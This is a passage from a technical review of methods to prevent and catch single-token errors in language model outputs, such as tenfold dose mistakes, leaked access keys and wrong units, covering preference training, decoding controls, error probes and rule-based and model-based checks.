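Applied to the morphine question, the formula can greatly increase the penalty on the wrong dose. In the earlier example of two separately written 400-word answers, the pushes on all the words added up to 160. The "0" in the preferred answer and the "5" in the rejected one accounted for about 1 of this, or 0.6%. If these two digits get a weight of 100 and every other token keeps a weight of 1, their share becomes

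$$\frac{100\times 1}{159+100\times 1}\approx 39\%$$

If every other token gets a weight of 0, their share is 100%.

However, a very large weight on the digit makes the margin grow quickly, and DPO's push fades as the margin grows. With $\beta=0.1$, most of the push is gone at a margin of 30, where $\beta\Delta_w=3$. Suppose training changes only the probabilities of the dose digits, and both answers have the same text before the dose. With a weight of 100, the margin reaches 30 when the log-odds of "0" over "5" have risen by 0.3, which cuts the odds of the overdose by only about a quarter. With a weight of 1 on the digits and 0 on everything else, the log-odds would have to rise by 30 to reach the same margin. Lowering the weights of harmless tokens is therefore better than raising the weight of the digit.

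Weights also amplify labeling mistakes. If a rater misses the overdose and prefers the answer that contains it, a large weight on the dose makes training raise the probability of "5" more.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model, PVminerLLM2's developers tested the parts of the method separately:

| Training | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on minimal pairs | 72.7 |
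| The same with token weights | 75.4 |
| The same with protection for uncertain tokens, but no weights | 78.8 |
| Both, with extra weight for examples containing rare labels | 80.8 |

Token weights recovered about half of what DPO had lost, but the model was still worse than before preference training. Protecting uncertain tokens, much as TAB-PO does, helped more than twice as much as token weights. The main problem seems to have been that correct tokens became less likely, not that wrong ones were penalized too little.

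The full method raised the F1 score for main labels by 4.4 points in this model and by 0.6 in a 70-billion-parameter model, but it lowered the scores for a few labels. The score for "build trust", a rare label, fell from 50% to 33%, perhaps because training had pushed the model too far toward similar labels. Similarly, training on pairs of look-alike drug names could conceivably reduce one mix-up while making the reverse one more common.

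### When nobody marks the critical token

In structured data, a program can find the important tokens by their field. Ordinary prose has no fields, so several methods calculate the token weights from the model itself.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, looked for tokens in the rejected answer that are worth keeping. They calculated the gradient for each of these tokens and compared it with the gradient for the preferred answer, and with the average gradient for all preferred answers in the data. If two gradients point the same way, making the token less likely would undo part of what the preferred answer teaches. Such a token therefore gets a smaller weight. If $s_t$ is the larger of the two similarity scores, the weight is

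$$w_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Even if the method identified the dose digit perfectly, the digit would get at most 2.7 times the weight of any other token in the rejected answer. GAW-PO can reduce the penalty on correct instructions about breathing, but it can't concentrate the penalty on one digit among 400 words.

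The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on about 209,000 pairs. The average over 11 benchmarks was 42.0 with GAW-PO, 41.0 with DPO and 41.3 with the best of six other methods. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.8, below DPO's 33.3. Its advantage over DPO was much larger when a low $\beta$ let the model move further from its starting point. At $\beta=0.002$, GAW-PO averaged 47.8, while DPO lost almost all of its performance. Random weights with the same average did worse than GAW-PO's, so a smaller penalty alone doesn't explain the gain. These results suggest that penalizing harmless tokens damages performance when training is aggressive. GAW-PO also needs considerably more computing, since calculating the weights took about 63 hours on a high-end chip, compared with 40 for a training run.

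*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) gives every token in the rejected answer a "risk" score, which measures how much more likely the token has become since DPO began, not how dangerous it is. Tokens with unusually high scores get an extra penalty, which grows stronger during training.

An overdose digit whose probability rises from 2% to 20% would score $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, and would probably get the penalty. A digit that already had a probability of 99% can't score more than about 0.01, because its probability has almost no room to rise. TLRS-DPO could therefore stop training from making a rare error common, but it wouldn't penalize an error the model already makes almost every time.

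Ji and Wan worked mainly with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Compared with DPO, their method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, from 62.8% to 73.4% and accuracy on GSM8K from 58.3% to 67.5%. When they deliberately reversed 20% of the preference labels, the win rate dropped by 2.9%, against 8.7% for DPO. The share of answers that Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, rated as safe rose from 76.2% to 86.8%. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring harm, but such classifiers look for things like abuse or help with crimes, so they could pass a helpful answer to a nurse that contains a tenfold overdose.

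Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, designed their weights for data in which some preference labels are wrong. In their theory, the best weight for a token is proportional to

$$e^{-\lambda\eta G_t}$$

where $\eta$ is the chance that the label is wrong, $G_t$ is the size of the gradient at that position and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights vary. Improbable tokens tend to have large gradients, so an overdose digit with a probability of 2% would get less weight than the harmless words around it. If $\lambda\eta=1$, a token with a gradient of 1 gets a weight of 0.37, and one with a gradient of 0.1 gets 0.90, before scaling.

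PVminerLLM2 does the opposite and gives critical tokens more weight. Which approach is better depends on how accurate the labels are. If raters usually notice a wrong dose, PORT weakens a correct penalty, but if they often miss it, PORT limits how much the model learns from their mistakes.

PORT also pairs tokens by position, so the 60th token of one answer is matched with the 60th of the other. This works for a minimal pair, but in two separately written answers, the dose digit may end up opposite an unrelated word. To save computing, PORT estimates the weights from how the tokens' probabilities rank within a batch, without calculating the gradients. Zhu and colleagues report that, on two sets of chatbot conversations with added label errors, it beat methods that treat each answer as a whole.

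TBPO, the method in *TokenRatio* by Nguyen and colleagues, applies the Bradley–Terry preference model to each choice of the next token, given the text so far, instead of to whole answers. After the words "Give morphine", for example, "0" and "5" would each have a score, and the difference between the scores would determine the chance of preferring one to the other. This describes a single-token failure well, but raters normally record only which answer they preferred, so the token scores still depend on whether raters noticed the wrong dose.

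### Penalizing the distance between numbers

A different approach changes how a model learns numbers from ordinary text, before any preference training. To make cross-entropy loss sensitive to numerical distance, Zausinger and colleagues added a number token loss. In one version, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{number}}=\sum_i p_i\,|v_i-v|$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a number token, $v_i$ is its value and $v$ is the correct value. Suppose a model gives 50 a probability of 90%. If the other 10% is on 49, the extra loss is 0.1, and if it is on 500, the extra loss is 45.

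The researchers tested the loss mainly on mathematical tasks, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, and found that it improved on cross-entropy alone. The similar penalty that Zuo and colleagues tested also worked in larger models.

The loss applies only where the correct token is a number, so it misses some dose errors. If a tokenizer separates digits and a model writes "500 mg" instead of "50 mg", the extra zero appears where "mg" should be, and the loss doesn't apply because the correct token is a unit. It would apply in the morphine example, where "5" replaces "0", but it would measure a distance of 5, not a tenfold overdose. A distance penalty also doesn't help with a missing "not" or a wrong drug name, though the negation training described earlier addresses how models read "not".

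### Would these methods reduce dangerous errors?

The extraction studies come closest to single-token failures, because one wrong label can make an otherwise correct record useless. But the models in those studies had F1 scores of around 80, so there were plenty of wrong labels to train on. Dangerous doses may be far rarer, and even if developers collected enough examples with targeted questions, they would still need a reliable way to recognize the wrong doses.

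Marking the critical tokens in ordinary prose is probably the easier part. A program could give extra weight to every digit, unit, negation and drug name. It would also mark harmless tokens, such as the "5" in "wait 5 minutes" and the "not" in "do not hesitate to call", but this should do little damage if those tokens are about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. A price from a rater, as in Whitfill and Slocum's training method, could measure how much a whole pair of answers matters, but it would not identify the token responsible.

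Marking the dose doesn't show whether it is right, so a developer needs a source such as a dosing guide to check it. A developer who knows the correct dose can replace the wrong one with it to create a minimal pair, in which DPO already contrasts the two digits directly. Token weights are therefore most useful for pairs of separately written answers, though protecting the correct tokens is useful in minimal pairs too.

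Measuring the effect on rare errors would take a large test. Suppose training cuts the rate of dangerous errors from one in 1,000 answers to one in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 95% confidence level, researchers would need about 47,000 answers from the model before training and as many after it. If they tested only dose questions, where the rate might fall from one in 50 to one in 100, they would need about 2,300 answers before training and as many after it.

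With an open model, researchers could avoid most of this sampling by reading the probabilities directly. They would take correct answers, stop each one just before the dose, and record how much probability the model gives to dangerous continuations before and after training. They could see a fall from 2% to 1% on a single question. This method would miss errors that depend on an unusual lead-in to the dose, so researchers would still need a smaller test with complete answers. Ko and colleagues have already made a similar measurement in mathematics.

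## What can be done while the answer is being written?

Software can prevent most errors caused by randomly picking an unlikely word while a model writes, and it can block any unit, dose or type of value that a developer has ruled out in advance. It is much worse at catching a wrong number that the rules allow and to which the model assigns a high probability. Access keys and passwords are the easiest case because developers usually don't need to give them to the model.

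### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Suppose that at the start of the morphine dose, a model gives "0" a probability of 99.8% and "5" a probability of 0.2%. One answer in 500 contains the overdose, or about 2,000 in a million. The risk also adds up when an answer contains many doses. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) explains that when a model copies a long string, the chance of any error is at most the sum of the chances at each position. A table of 50 doses, each with a 0.2% chance of error, has just under a 10% chance of containing at least one error.

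As in the earlier example, a lower temperature makes unlucky draws rarer but a wrong first choice more common:

| Temperature | Overdoses per million answers if "5" starts at 0.2% | Overdoses per million answers if "5" starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 8,300 | 577,000 |
| 1.0 | 2,000 | 600,000 |
| 0.7 | 140 | 641,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 692,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Truncation deletes unlikely tokens before the draw and scales up the rest. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, describes three common rules:

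- **Top-k** keeps the *k* most probable tokens.
- **Top-p** keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*.
- **Min-p** keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability.

At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.95 or a min-p of 0.05 would remove the "5" with a probability of 0.2%. A top-p of 0.999 would keep it, and so would a top-k of 40 if "5" is among the 40 most probable tokens. If "5" had a probability of 6%, all of these settings could keep it. If "5" had 98% and "0" had 2%, a top-p of 0.95 would remove the correct "0" and keep the "5", because truncation always keeps the model's most probable token.

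Accuracy tests provide little evidence about whether truncation prevents rare errors. La Rosa tested 13 open models on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, mostly because they rambled or never gave an answer. Truncation recovered most of that loss. On models that kept their accuracy, it produced no detectable gain at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, which are close to the usual defaults. But the test could not rule out a gain of up to 9 points, so it could not have detected the removal of an error that occurs in 0.2% of answers.

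A temperature of 0 isn't always the most accurate setting either. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a better one in roughly 40% of the combinations of model and document length, though changing the temperature rarely moved overall accuracy by more than 3 points. Always taking the top token also tends to produce flat, repetitive text, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

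A compromise is to turn off random sampling only where a random draw could ruin a solution that the model would otherwise get right. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) studied such places in *Control the Temperature*. In one problem about the cost of sports gear, the model's top choice for a number was 20, which led to the correct total of 115. Drawing 30 instead led to a wrong total of 105. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognize these places from the model's internal state and switch to the top token there, so the model could still vary its wording elsewhere.

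With Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, this gave a better balance of accuracy and variety than min-p, although the difference was small at temperatures of 0.5 and below. The classifier learned only from problems that the model solved when it always took its first choice, so it can't help when the first choice is a wrong digit, as in the deterministic errors described earlier.

### Allowing only certain tokens

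Constrained decoding can block a wrong token even if the model gives it a probability of 99%. It works like this:

1. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
2. A checking program works out which tokens could still lead to an allowed answer, given the text so far. The rules may come from a list or from a grammar, a formal description of what the text may look like.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 100%.
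4. The decoder draws a token from those that remain, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose a pharmacy's list allows 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 mg for the baby, and the tokenizer makes each digit a separate token. At the start of the dose, the checker allows only "0", so the model can't write "5" there, however high a probability it assigns to that digit. The checker then allows only a decimal point, then "4", "5" or "6", and finally only "mg".

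If the software limits the model to a list of doses used for babies, the model can still write 0.6 mg when the right dose is 0.5 mg. A list for patients of all ages would also allow a tenfold error, because it would have to include both 0.5 mg and 5 mg. To shorten the list, the software needs the baby's weight and a dosing guide, and by then it has nearly worked out the dose without the model.

Format rules catch even less. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) tested models on simple number questions, and every failure by one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, was a wrong number in the correct format. A grammar also can't catch a missing "not" in a warning, because the sentence is grammatical with or without it.

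A careless rule can even create an error. Suppose a developer wants all doses in milligrams and allows only "mg" after a number. If the model is partway through writing "500 mcg" (0.5 mg), it has already written "500" when the rule takes effect. The result is "500 mg", a thousandfold overdose. A list of complete allowed doses avoids this because it rules out "500" from the start.

### Code with types

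Constrained decoding suits programming because programming languages have strict rules. Many languages give each value a type, such as number or text, and reject a program that uses the wrong one. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built a checker for TypeScript, a typed language, that tests whether an unfinished program can still be completed with correct types. In one example, CodeLlama 34B passed a number to a function that needs text. The checker rejected the next token, and the model converted the number to text instead.

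Type errors made up 94% of the errors that stopped the models' programs from compiling, and syntax errors only 6%. Checking types while the models wrote or translated programs cut compilation errors by 75% on one benchmark and 52% on another. But a program can have the right types and still do the wrong thing, and the share of new programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% on average. For Qwen2.5 32B, it went from 79.6% to 81.8% on one benchmark. The checking also made writing a program 39% to 52% slower on average.

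In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) later found that the same method did more harm than good. They ran the same six models with and without the type checker. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B passed the tests 82.3% of the time without the checker and 72.3% with it. The checker doesn't cover all of TypeScript, so it sometimes rejects valid code, such as a call to a function that the program defines further down. The model then has to continue with code to which it assigns a low probability, and it may keep writing until it runs out of time.

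The different setups probably explain much of the disagreement. Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without help and used the checker only to rewrite the others. Biagiola and colleagues applied the checker to every program from the first token, so it could also spoil programs that would have been fine without it.

Biagiola and colleagues also tested syntax rules alone. A complete set of rules raised the share of correct programs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Incomplete rules lowered it by up to 97%. An incomplete dose list could do similar damage. If someone forgot to include 0.5 mg, a model that would otherwise have written that dose would have to write 0.4 or 0.6 mg instead, and the answer would not show the substitution.

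Types don't usually catch wrong values or units. The price in the Moonwell loss was a valid number whether it was in ether or in dollars. Programmers can define a separate type for each currency, and a checker would then reject a price in ether where the program needs one in dollars. But they have to think of the distinction beforehand, and a type for milligrams would still accept both 0.5 and 5.

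### Doubt about a single token

Where no rule separates a right word from a wrong one, software can look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output. The simplest is token entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities for the next token. It takes almost no computation, but it misses many single-token failures.

An entropy check would miss the unlucky draw at the start of this section. With "0" at 99.8% and "5" at 0.2%, the entropy is only 0.014, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two tokens, and it stays the same whichever token is drawn. Checking the probability of the chosen token would catch the error, though truncation would usually have removed such an unlikely token already. If the wrong token, "5", has a probability of 99.8%, neither check would catch it.

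The signal also fades quickly. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Snel and Oh in which entropy had an AUC of nearly 0.8 on the first token of a false passage in a model's answer, but was close to guessing on the later ones. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong item than to a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The fading is a concern for dose errors such as 1500 mg instead of 150 mg, where the extra zero comes at the end of the number.

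### Disagreement between answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If each answer has a 0.2% chance of containing the overdose, taking the majority of three independent answers cuts the overdoses from 2,000 per million to about 12. But if the chance is 60%, the vote raises it to 65%.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They drew 15 extra answers per question and called an error self-consistent if they all meant the same as the model's first-choice answer. They tested semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its AUC was 0.88 on errors where the answers varied but 0.46 on self-consistent errors, slightly worse than guessing.

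Larger models made fewer errors that vary than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A model from another family may help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added signals from a second model's internal state to a detector, its AUC on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors in science rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

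Reasoning before answering makes wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else about the models. On one mathematics benchmark, two wrong answers to the same problem from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without it. Reasoning dialled up the chance of a match in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks.

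With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. But when a reasoning model is wrong, checking whether its answers agree is less likely to reveal the error.

Giving more weight to confident answers didn't reliably beat a simple majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of voting method, model and benchmark that Althoubi tried. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the answer was a sign that it was right when reasoning was off, but that it was wrong when reasoning was on. An alarm threshold that a hospital set in one mode could therefore work backwards in the other.

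Confident errors are also common on facts that a model has stated correctly at other times. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of errors on such facts were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that about 20% of such errors were made with high certainty in one test of a Mistral model. These confident errors limit what any alarm based only on confidence can catch.

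### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is used to find signs of error in a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes for each token. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It runs while the model writes and adds very little computation.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each detail as supported or not. Some probes also made small changes to the language model itself to improve detection. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on medical questions from HealthBench, which the researchers had not used in training:

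| Signal | AUC | Invented details caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.65 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 26% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with changes to the model | 0.91 | 71% |

The best probe caught almost three times as many invented details as token entropy. But a 10% false-alarm rate means about two false alarms in an answer with 20 correct details. As with LLM judges, a larger share of the alarms are false when errors are rare. If one dose in 1,000 is wrong and the probe does equally well on doses, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

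The labels were imperfect too. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, their labeling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

It's unclear how well these probes would catch wrong doses. Obeso and colleagues point out that many false statements wrongly connect real things, so there is no invented detail to find. "Morphine 5 mg" is an example, because the drug and the dose both exist and only the combination is wrong for the baby. But the best probe had an AUC of 0.88 on solutions to mathematics problems, which it had not seen in training. That suggests it picks up some general sign of error.

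The researchers also had a system stop and say "I don't know" when the probe's score got too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but meaningfully reducing false answers also eliminated about half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes aren't yet reliable enough for high-stakes use.

A monitor called *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) had similar results. It caught 68% of the tokens in false names and similar details, and 72% of the tokens it flagged were false. On average, it flagged an error 1.2 tokens after the error began, so a system would often have to delete text that a user may already have seen.

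Probes don't beat simpler signals in every study. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that a model's output confidence predicted errors better than probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. Answer length may explain some of the disagreement, since on short trivia questions Obeso and colleagues' simple probe also did slightly worse than entropy for Llama 3.1 8B (AUC 0.92 against 0.94).

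*Detection Without Correction* also tested whether the signal could be used to fix errors, by pushing the activations of seven models away from the pattern that the probe associated with false answers. This corrected none of the errors. A probe can therefore trigger a pause to look up a dose, but it can't supply the correct dose.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

A filter can delete passwords from an answer before the user sees it, but it only makes leaks rarer. Suppose a model would reveal a password in one answer in 1,000 and a filter catches 99% of these leaks. Ten million answers would still contain about 100 leaks. The filter may also miss a password that the model writes backwards or splits over two lines.

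A model can't copy a password that never enters its context, the text it works from. It could produce the password only by guessing it or by having seen it in training. A random key of 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possible values, so guessing it is practically impossible, whatever the temperature, the model's training or the user's instructions.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for AI agents that connect to other services. The agent names the service it needs, such as the code-hosting site GitHub. Software outside the agent's reach adds the access key to the request and sends it, but only to the address registered for that key. The agent sees the reply. This prevents the agent's code from accidentally printing the key while a programmer is debugging. Such printing was the main cause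 of leaks in the study of agent skills described earlier.

In September 2026, the researchers ran 16 checks on a working version of this system, and all had the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded even though they could not find the key in the agent's settings or in the files they searched. The key also didn't appear in the replies from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive.

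An economic data service rejected one connection because the system put the key in another part of the request instead of in the web address. The mistake exposed nothing, but it shows that the keys still have to be set up correctly.

This is a small test by the company that sells the system, and only one connection to a service worked. Kenney and colleagues did not test what happens if an approved service redirects a request elsewhere or if an attacker controls that service. The system also doesn't limit what an agent does with its access, so an agent that can't see the key to a database may still delete the wrong records.

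The method works for access keys because the model can do its job without receiving them. A model that summarizes a patient's record has to receive the record, so other safeguards have to keep it private.

### Errors in the serving software

Even a model with the right probabilities can write the wrong token if the software that runs it has a bug. This happened to Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the company's account, describes three bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other two affected how the software chose tokens.

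From August 25, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious mistakes in code. Anthropic fixed this by September 2.

The other bug came from a hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Anthropic had accepted that this method might make mistakes among the least probable ones, but the fault sometimes made it drop the most probable token, so it could not be selected. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to two other models.

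In the morphine example, losing the "0" would leave "5" as the most probable token. The probability of an overdose would rise from 0.2% to almost 100%, and to exactly 100% at a temperature of 0. There is no report that the bug caused a wrong dose, but a wrong digit would have been harder to notice than a Thai character.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. McAllister says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which makes those mistakes hard to see in an overall score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. The company switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, accepting a small loss of speed.

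InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the online commenter Mike Hearn criticizing an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one part of a program at a time. A test could give the software a known set of probabilities and confirm that the top token is kept. But running it once might have missed this bug, because the same prompt could work one time and fail the next, and the fault could depend on what else the chip was computing. The test would have to run repeatedly under the same conditions as real requests. Anthropic now runs its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

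## Which checks catch the error before it does harm?

A check is most reliable when it compares the output with a separate record of what is right, such as the original prescription or a dosing guide. Without such a record, fixed rules catch values far out of range but miss wrong values that look normal. The best current models catch nearly all large planted errors in calculations. In one test, pharmacists working without help missed almost half of the faulty prescriptions. A second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first.

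### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a short program that rejects any output outside a stated limit. It is cheap and gives the same verdict every time. Four common kinds would handle a wrong token like this:

| Rule | Wrong token it stops | Wrong token it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dose range for the baby's weight | 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg | 0.8 mg instead of 0.5 mg |
| Unit check in code | A price in ether where the code needs dollars | 50 mg instead of 50 mcg |
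| Price bound of 10% around the last price | $1.12 instead of $2,200 | $2,020 instead of $2,200 |
| Secret scanner | An access key in a known format | The password Tulip4471 |

Suppose a hospital allows 0.05 to 0.1 mg of morphine per kilogram, and a baby weighs 8 kg. The range is 0.4 to 0.8 mg, so the program rejects 5 mg. But if someone typed the weight as 80 kg, the range becomes 4 to 8 mg, and the program accepts the 5 mg overdose and rejects the correct dose.

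A limit on single doses also misses errors in how often to take a drug. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of methotrexate, where copying "20 mg once weekly" as "20 mg once daily" could kill the patient. Each dose matches the prescription, but the weekly total is seven times too high. Catching this error requires a separate limit on the weekly total.

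Unit checks attach a unit to each number and reject calculations that combine incompatible ones, such as a weight and a volume. But milligrams and micrograms are both weights, so the software converts between them without raising an alarm. Some units measure different quantities but have the same dimensions. The gray and the sievert, two units of radiation dose, both equal one joule per kilogram. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), which tests models on calculations for radiation treatment and medical imaging, uses a grading program that treats them as different quantities, which a check of dimensions alone would not do.

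A price bound would have rejected the $1.12 price in the Moonwell loss. It would also reject a correct price after a real fall of 15%, perhaps just when a lending service most needs it. Secret scanners search for the formats of known access keys or for long strings that look random. They miss an ordinary-looking password unless they have a list of the actual passwords, which someone then has to protect.

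None of the four rules would catch a missing "not" in a warning.

Nusrat tested a range check by itself, flagging any result outside the middle 95% of correct results for that kind of calculation. The check caught 37% of 150 planted errors, even though more than half of the errors changed the result by over 20%. It also flagged 5% of 150 correct results. Range checks work best for quantities that vary little. If correct values run from 1 to 100, a range check won't catch a 50 that should be a 5.

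Even the four best models in Nusrat's test sometimes gave answers that were wrong by a factor of ten. Working without tools such as code execution, they made this error in three of 2,100 answers to calculation questions, or about one in 700, although all three came from the same kind of calculation.

### Comparing the output with the request

Code can satisfy every format rule and still do the wrong thing. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, studied this in MOOSE, a program that simulates physical processes such as heat flow. Each block in a MOOSE input file adds a term or condition to the equations it solves, so software can work backwards from the file to the equations. Their method has four steps:

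1. A language model reads the user's request and lists the equation terms, boundary conditions, starting conditions and material values it calls for.
2. The model writes the input file.
3. A fixed program reconstructs the equations from the file.
4. The program compares them with the list and sends any mismatches back to the model to fix.

The file's score is the weighted share of comparisons it passes:

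$$\text{score}=1-\frac{\sum_j w_j f_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $f_j$ is 1 if comparison $j$ fails and 0 if it passes, and $w_j$ is the comparison's importance. For the results below, the researchers scored each file against an expert's version and counted any file that scored below 0.85 as having the wrong physics.

Researchers tested three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 220 problems. When the models had only the messages from running their files to guide repairs, 39% to 40% of the files ran but encoded the wrong physics. Feedback from the equations reduced this to between 28% and 31%. Repairing a file just to make it run can do damage. If a block refers to something undefined, a model may delete the whole block, which removes the error message but also part of the equation.

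The method is weakest on the errors that most resemble single-token failures. Of 766 faulty files that models wrote without feedback, 12.5% were wrong only in coefficients or material values. These files scored 0.94 on average, well above the cut-off.

Suppose a file describes fluid seeping through uniform rock between two fixed pressures, but gives the viscosity as 0.01 instead of 0.001. The equation has the same terms, the simulation runs, and the pressure map is unchanged, but the fluid flows ten times too slowly.

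Song and colleagues therefore added a separate comparison of the values. Of the 176 files they could compare, 32 had a high score for structure but wrong values. When a model was given the list of mismatches, it corrected every value in 21 of 22 test files. But the comparison needs a reference with the right values. In ordinary use, that reference is the model's own reading of the request, so if the model misreads 0.001 as 0.01 at the first step, the reference and the file will agree on the wrong value.

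Pharmacies have a better reference to check against, because the doctor's prescription exists before anyone writes the patient's directions. At Amazon Pharmacy, technicians turn the doctor's wording into standard directions, and pharmacists verify them. Pais and colleagues built a system called MEDIC that extracts the dose, route, frequency and other parts of a direction and suggests a complete sentence. It also compares the technician's text with the doctor's, part by part, so a typed "once daily" would conflict with the doctor's "once weekly".

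Five fixed rules stop MEDIC from making a suggestion if a part of the direction conflicts with the pharmacy's drug database, a part has several values, there is a dose but no verb, the frequency is missing, or a tablet or capsule has no dose. These rules mostly test whether a direction is complete and consistent, not whether its numbers are right.

Much of MEDIC's advantage came from withholding suggestions on about 20% of prescriptions. Across all 1,200 prescriptions, another model, trained on 1.5 million directions, made about 1.5 times as many errors as MEDIC. But where MEDIC did make a suggestion, the other model made 42% fewer errors. Most of the other model's errors were therefore on prescriptions MEDIC left to technicians, and the comparison didn't count any mistakes the technicians might make on those.

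In live use, MEDIC reduced near misses (errors that a pharmacist catches before they reach the patient) by 33%. This is promising, but near misses would also fall if pharmacists trusted MEDIC's suggestions too much and caught fewer errors. Rechecking a random sample of verified directions would show whether pharmacists were missing more errors.

### Review by a second model

A second model can look for errors that nobody has written a rule for. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this, asked models and two doctors whether clinical notes contained an error. About half of the 925 notes had one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. The doctors, who judged 569 of the notes, were right 80% and 72% of the time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 70% of the time.

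OpenAI's o1-preview did almost as well, with 67%, but made different mistakes. According to the study's figures for accuracy and each error type, it caught 95% of the errors but wrongly flagged about 62% of the correct notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 63% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 22% of the correct notes.

The wording of the instructions matters a great deal. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) found in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* that GPT-5 scored 67% with the original instructions and 79% on the same notes after software had repeatedly rewritten the instructions using GPT-5's comments on past mistakes. On the part of the test based on real hospital notes, it reached 73%, below both doctors (76% and 77%). *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to ten types of error and three languages, but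 still put wrong doses and wrong drugs in the same category.

Checks work better with access to reference material. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-14B, 213 prescriptions from a Chinese hospital and the official package insert for each drug. The model flagged all 62 faulty prescriptions, but also 15 of the 151 correct ones. The inserts cut the share of reviews containing a false statement from 20% to 5%.

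The best models of late 2026 rarely miss an error in a calculation or flag a correct one as wrong. Nusrat gave 12 models a colleague's result, along with all the inputs, and asked whether it was right. Five caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors and flagged at most 4% of the correct results. The weaker models flagged many more correct results, though several flagged fewer when they could also see the colleague's working. With the working shown, gpt-oss-20b flagged 5% of correct results instead of 39%, but it missed 18% of the errors instead of 4%.

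| Reviewer | Material | Errors missed | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | Clinical notes | 5% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Clinical notes | 37% | 22% |
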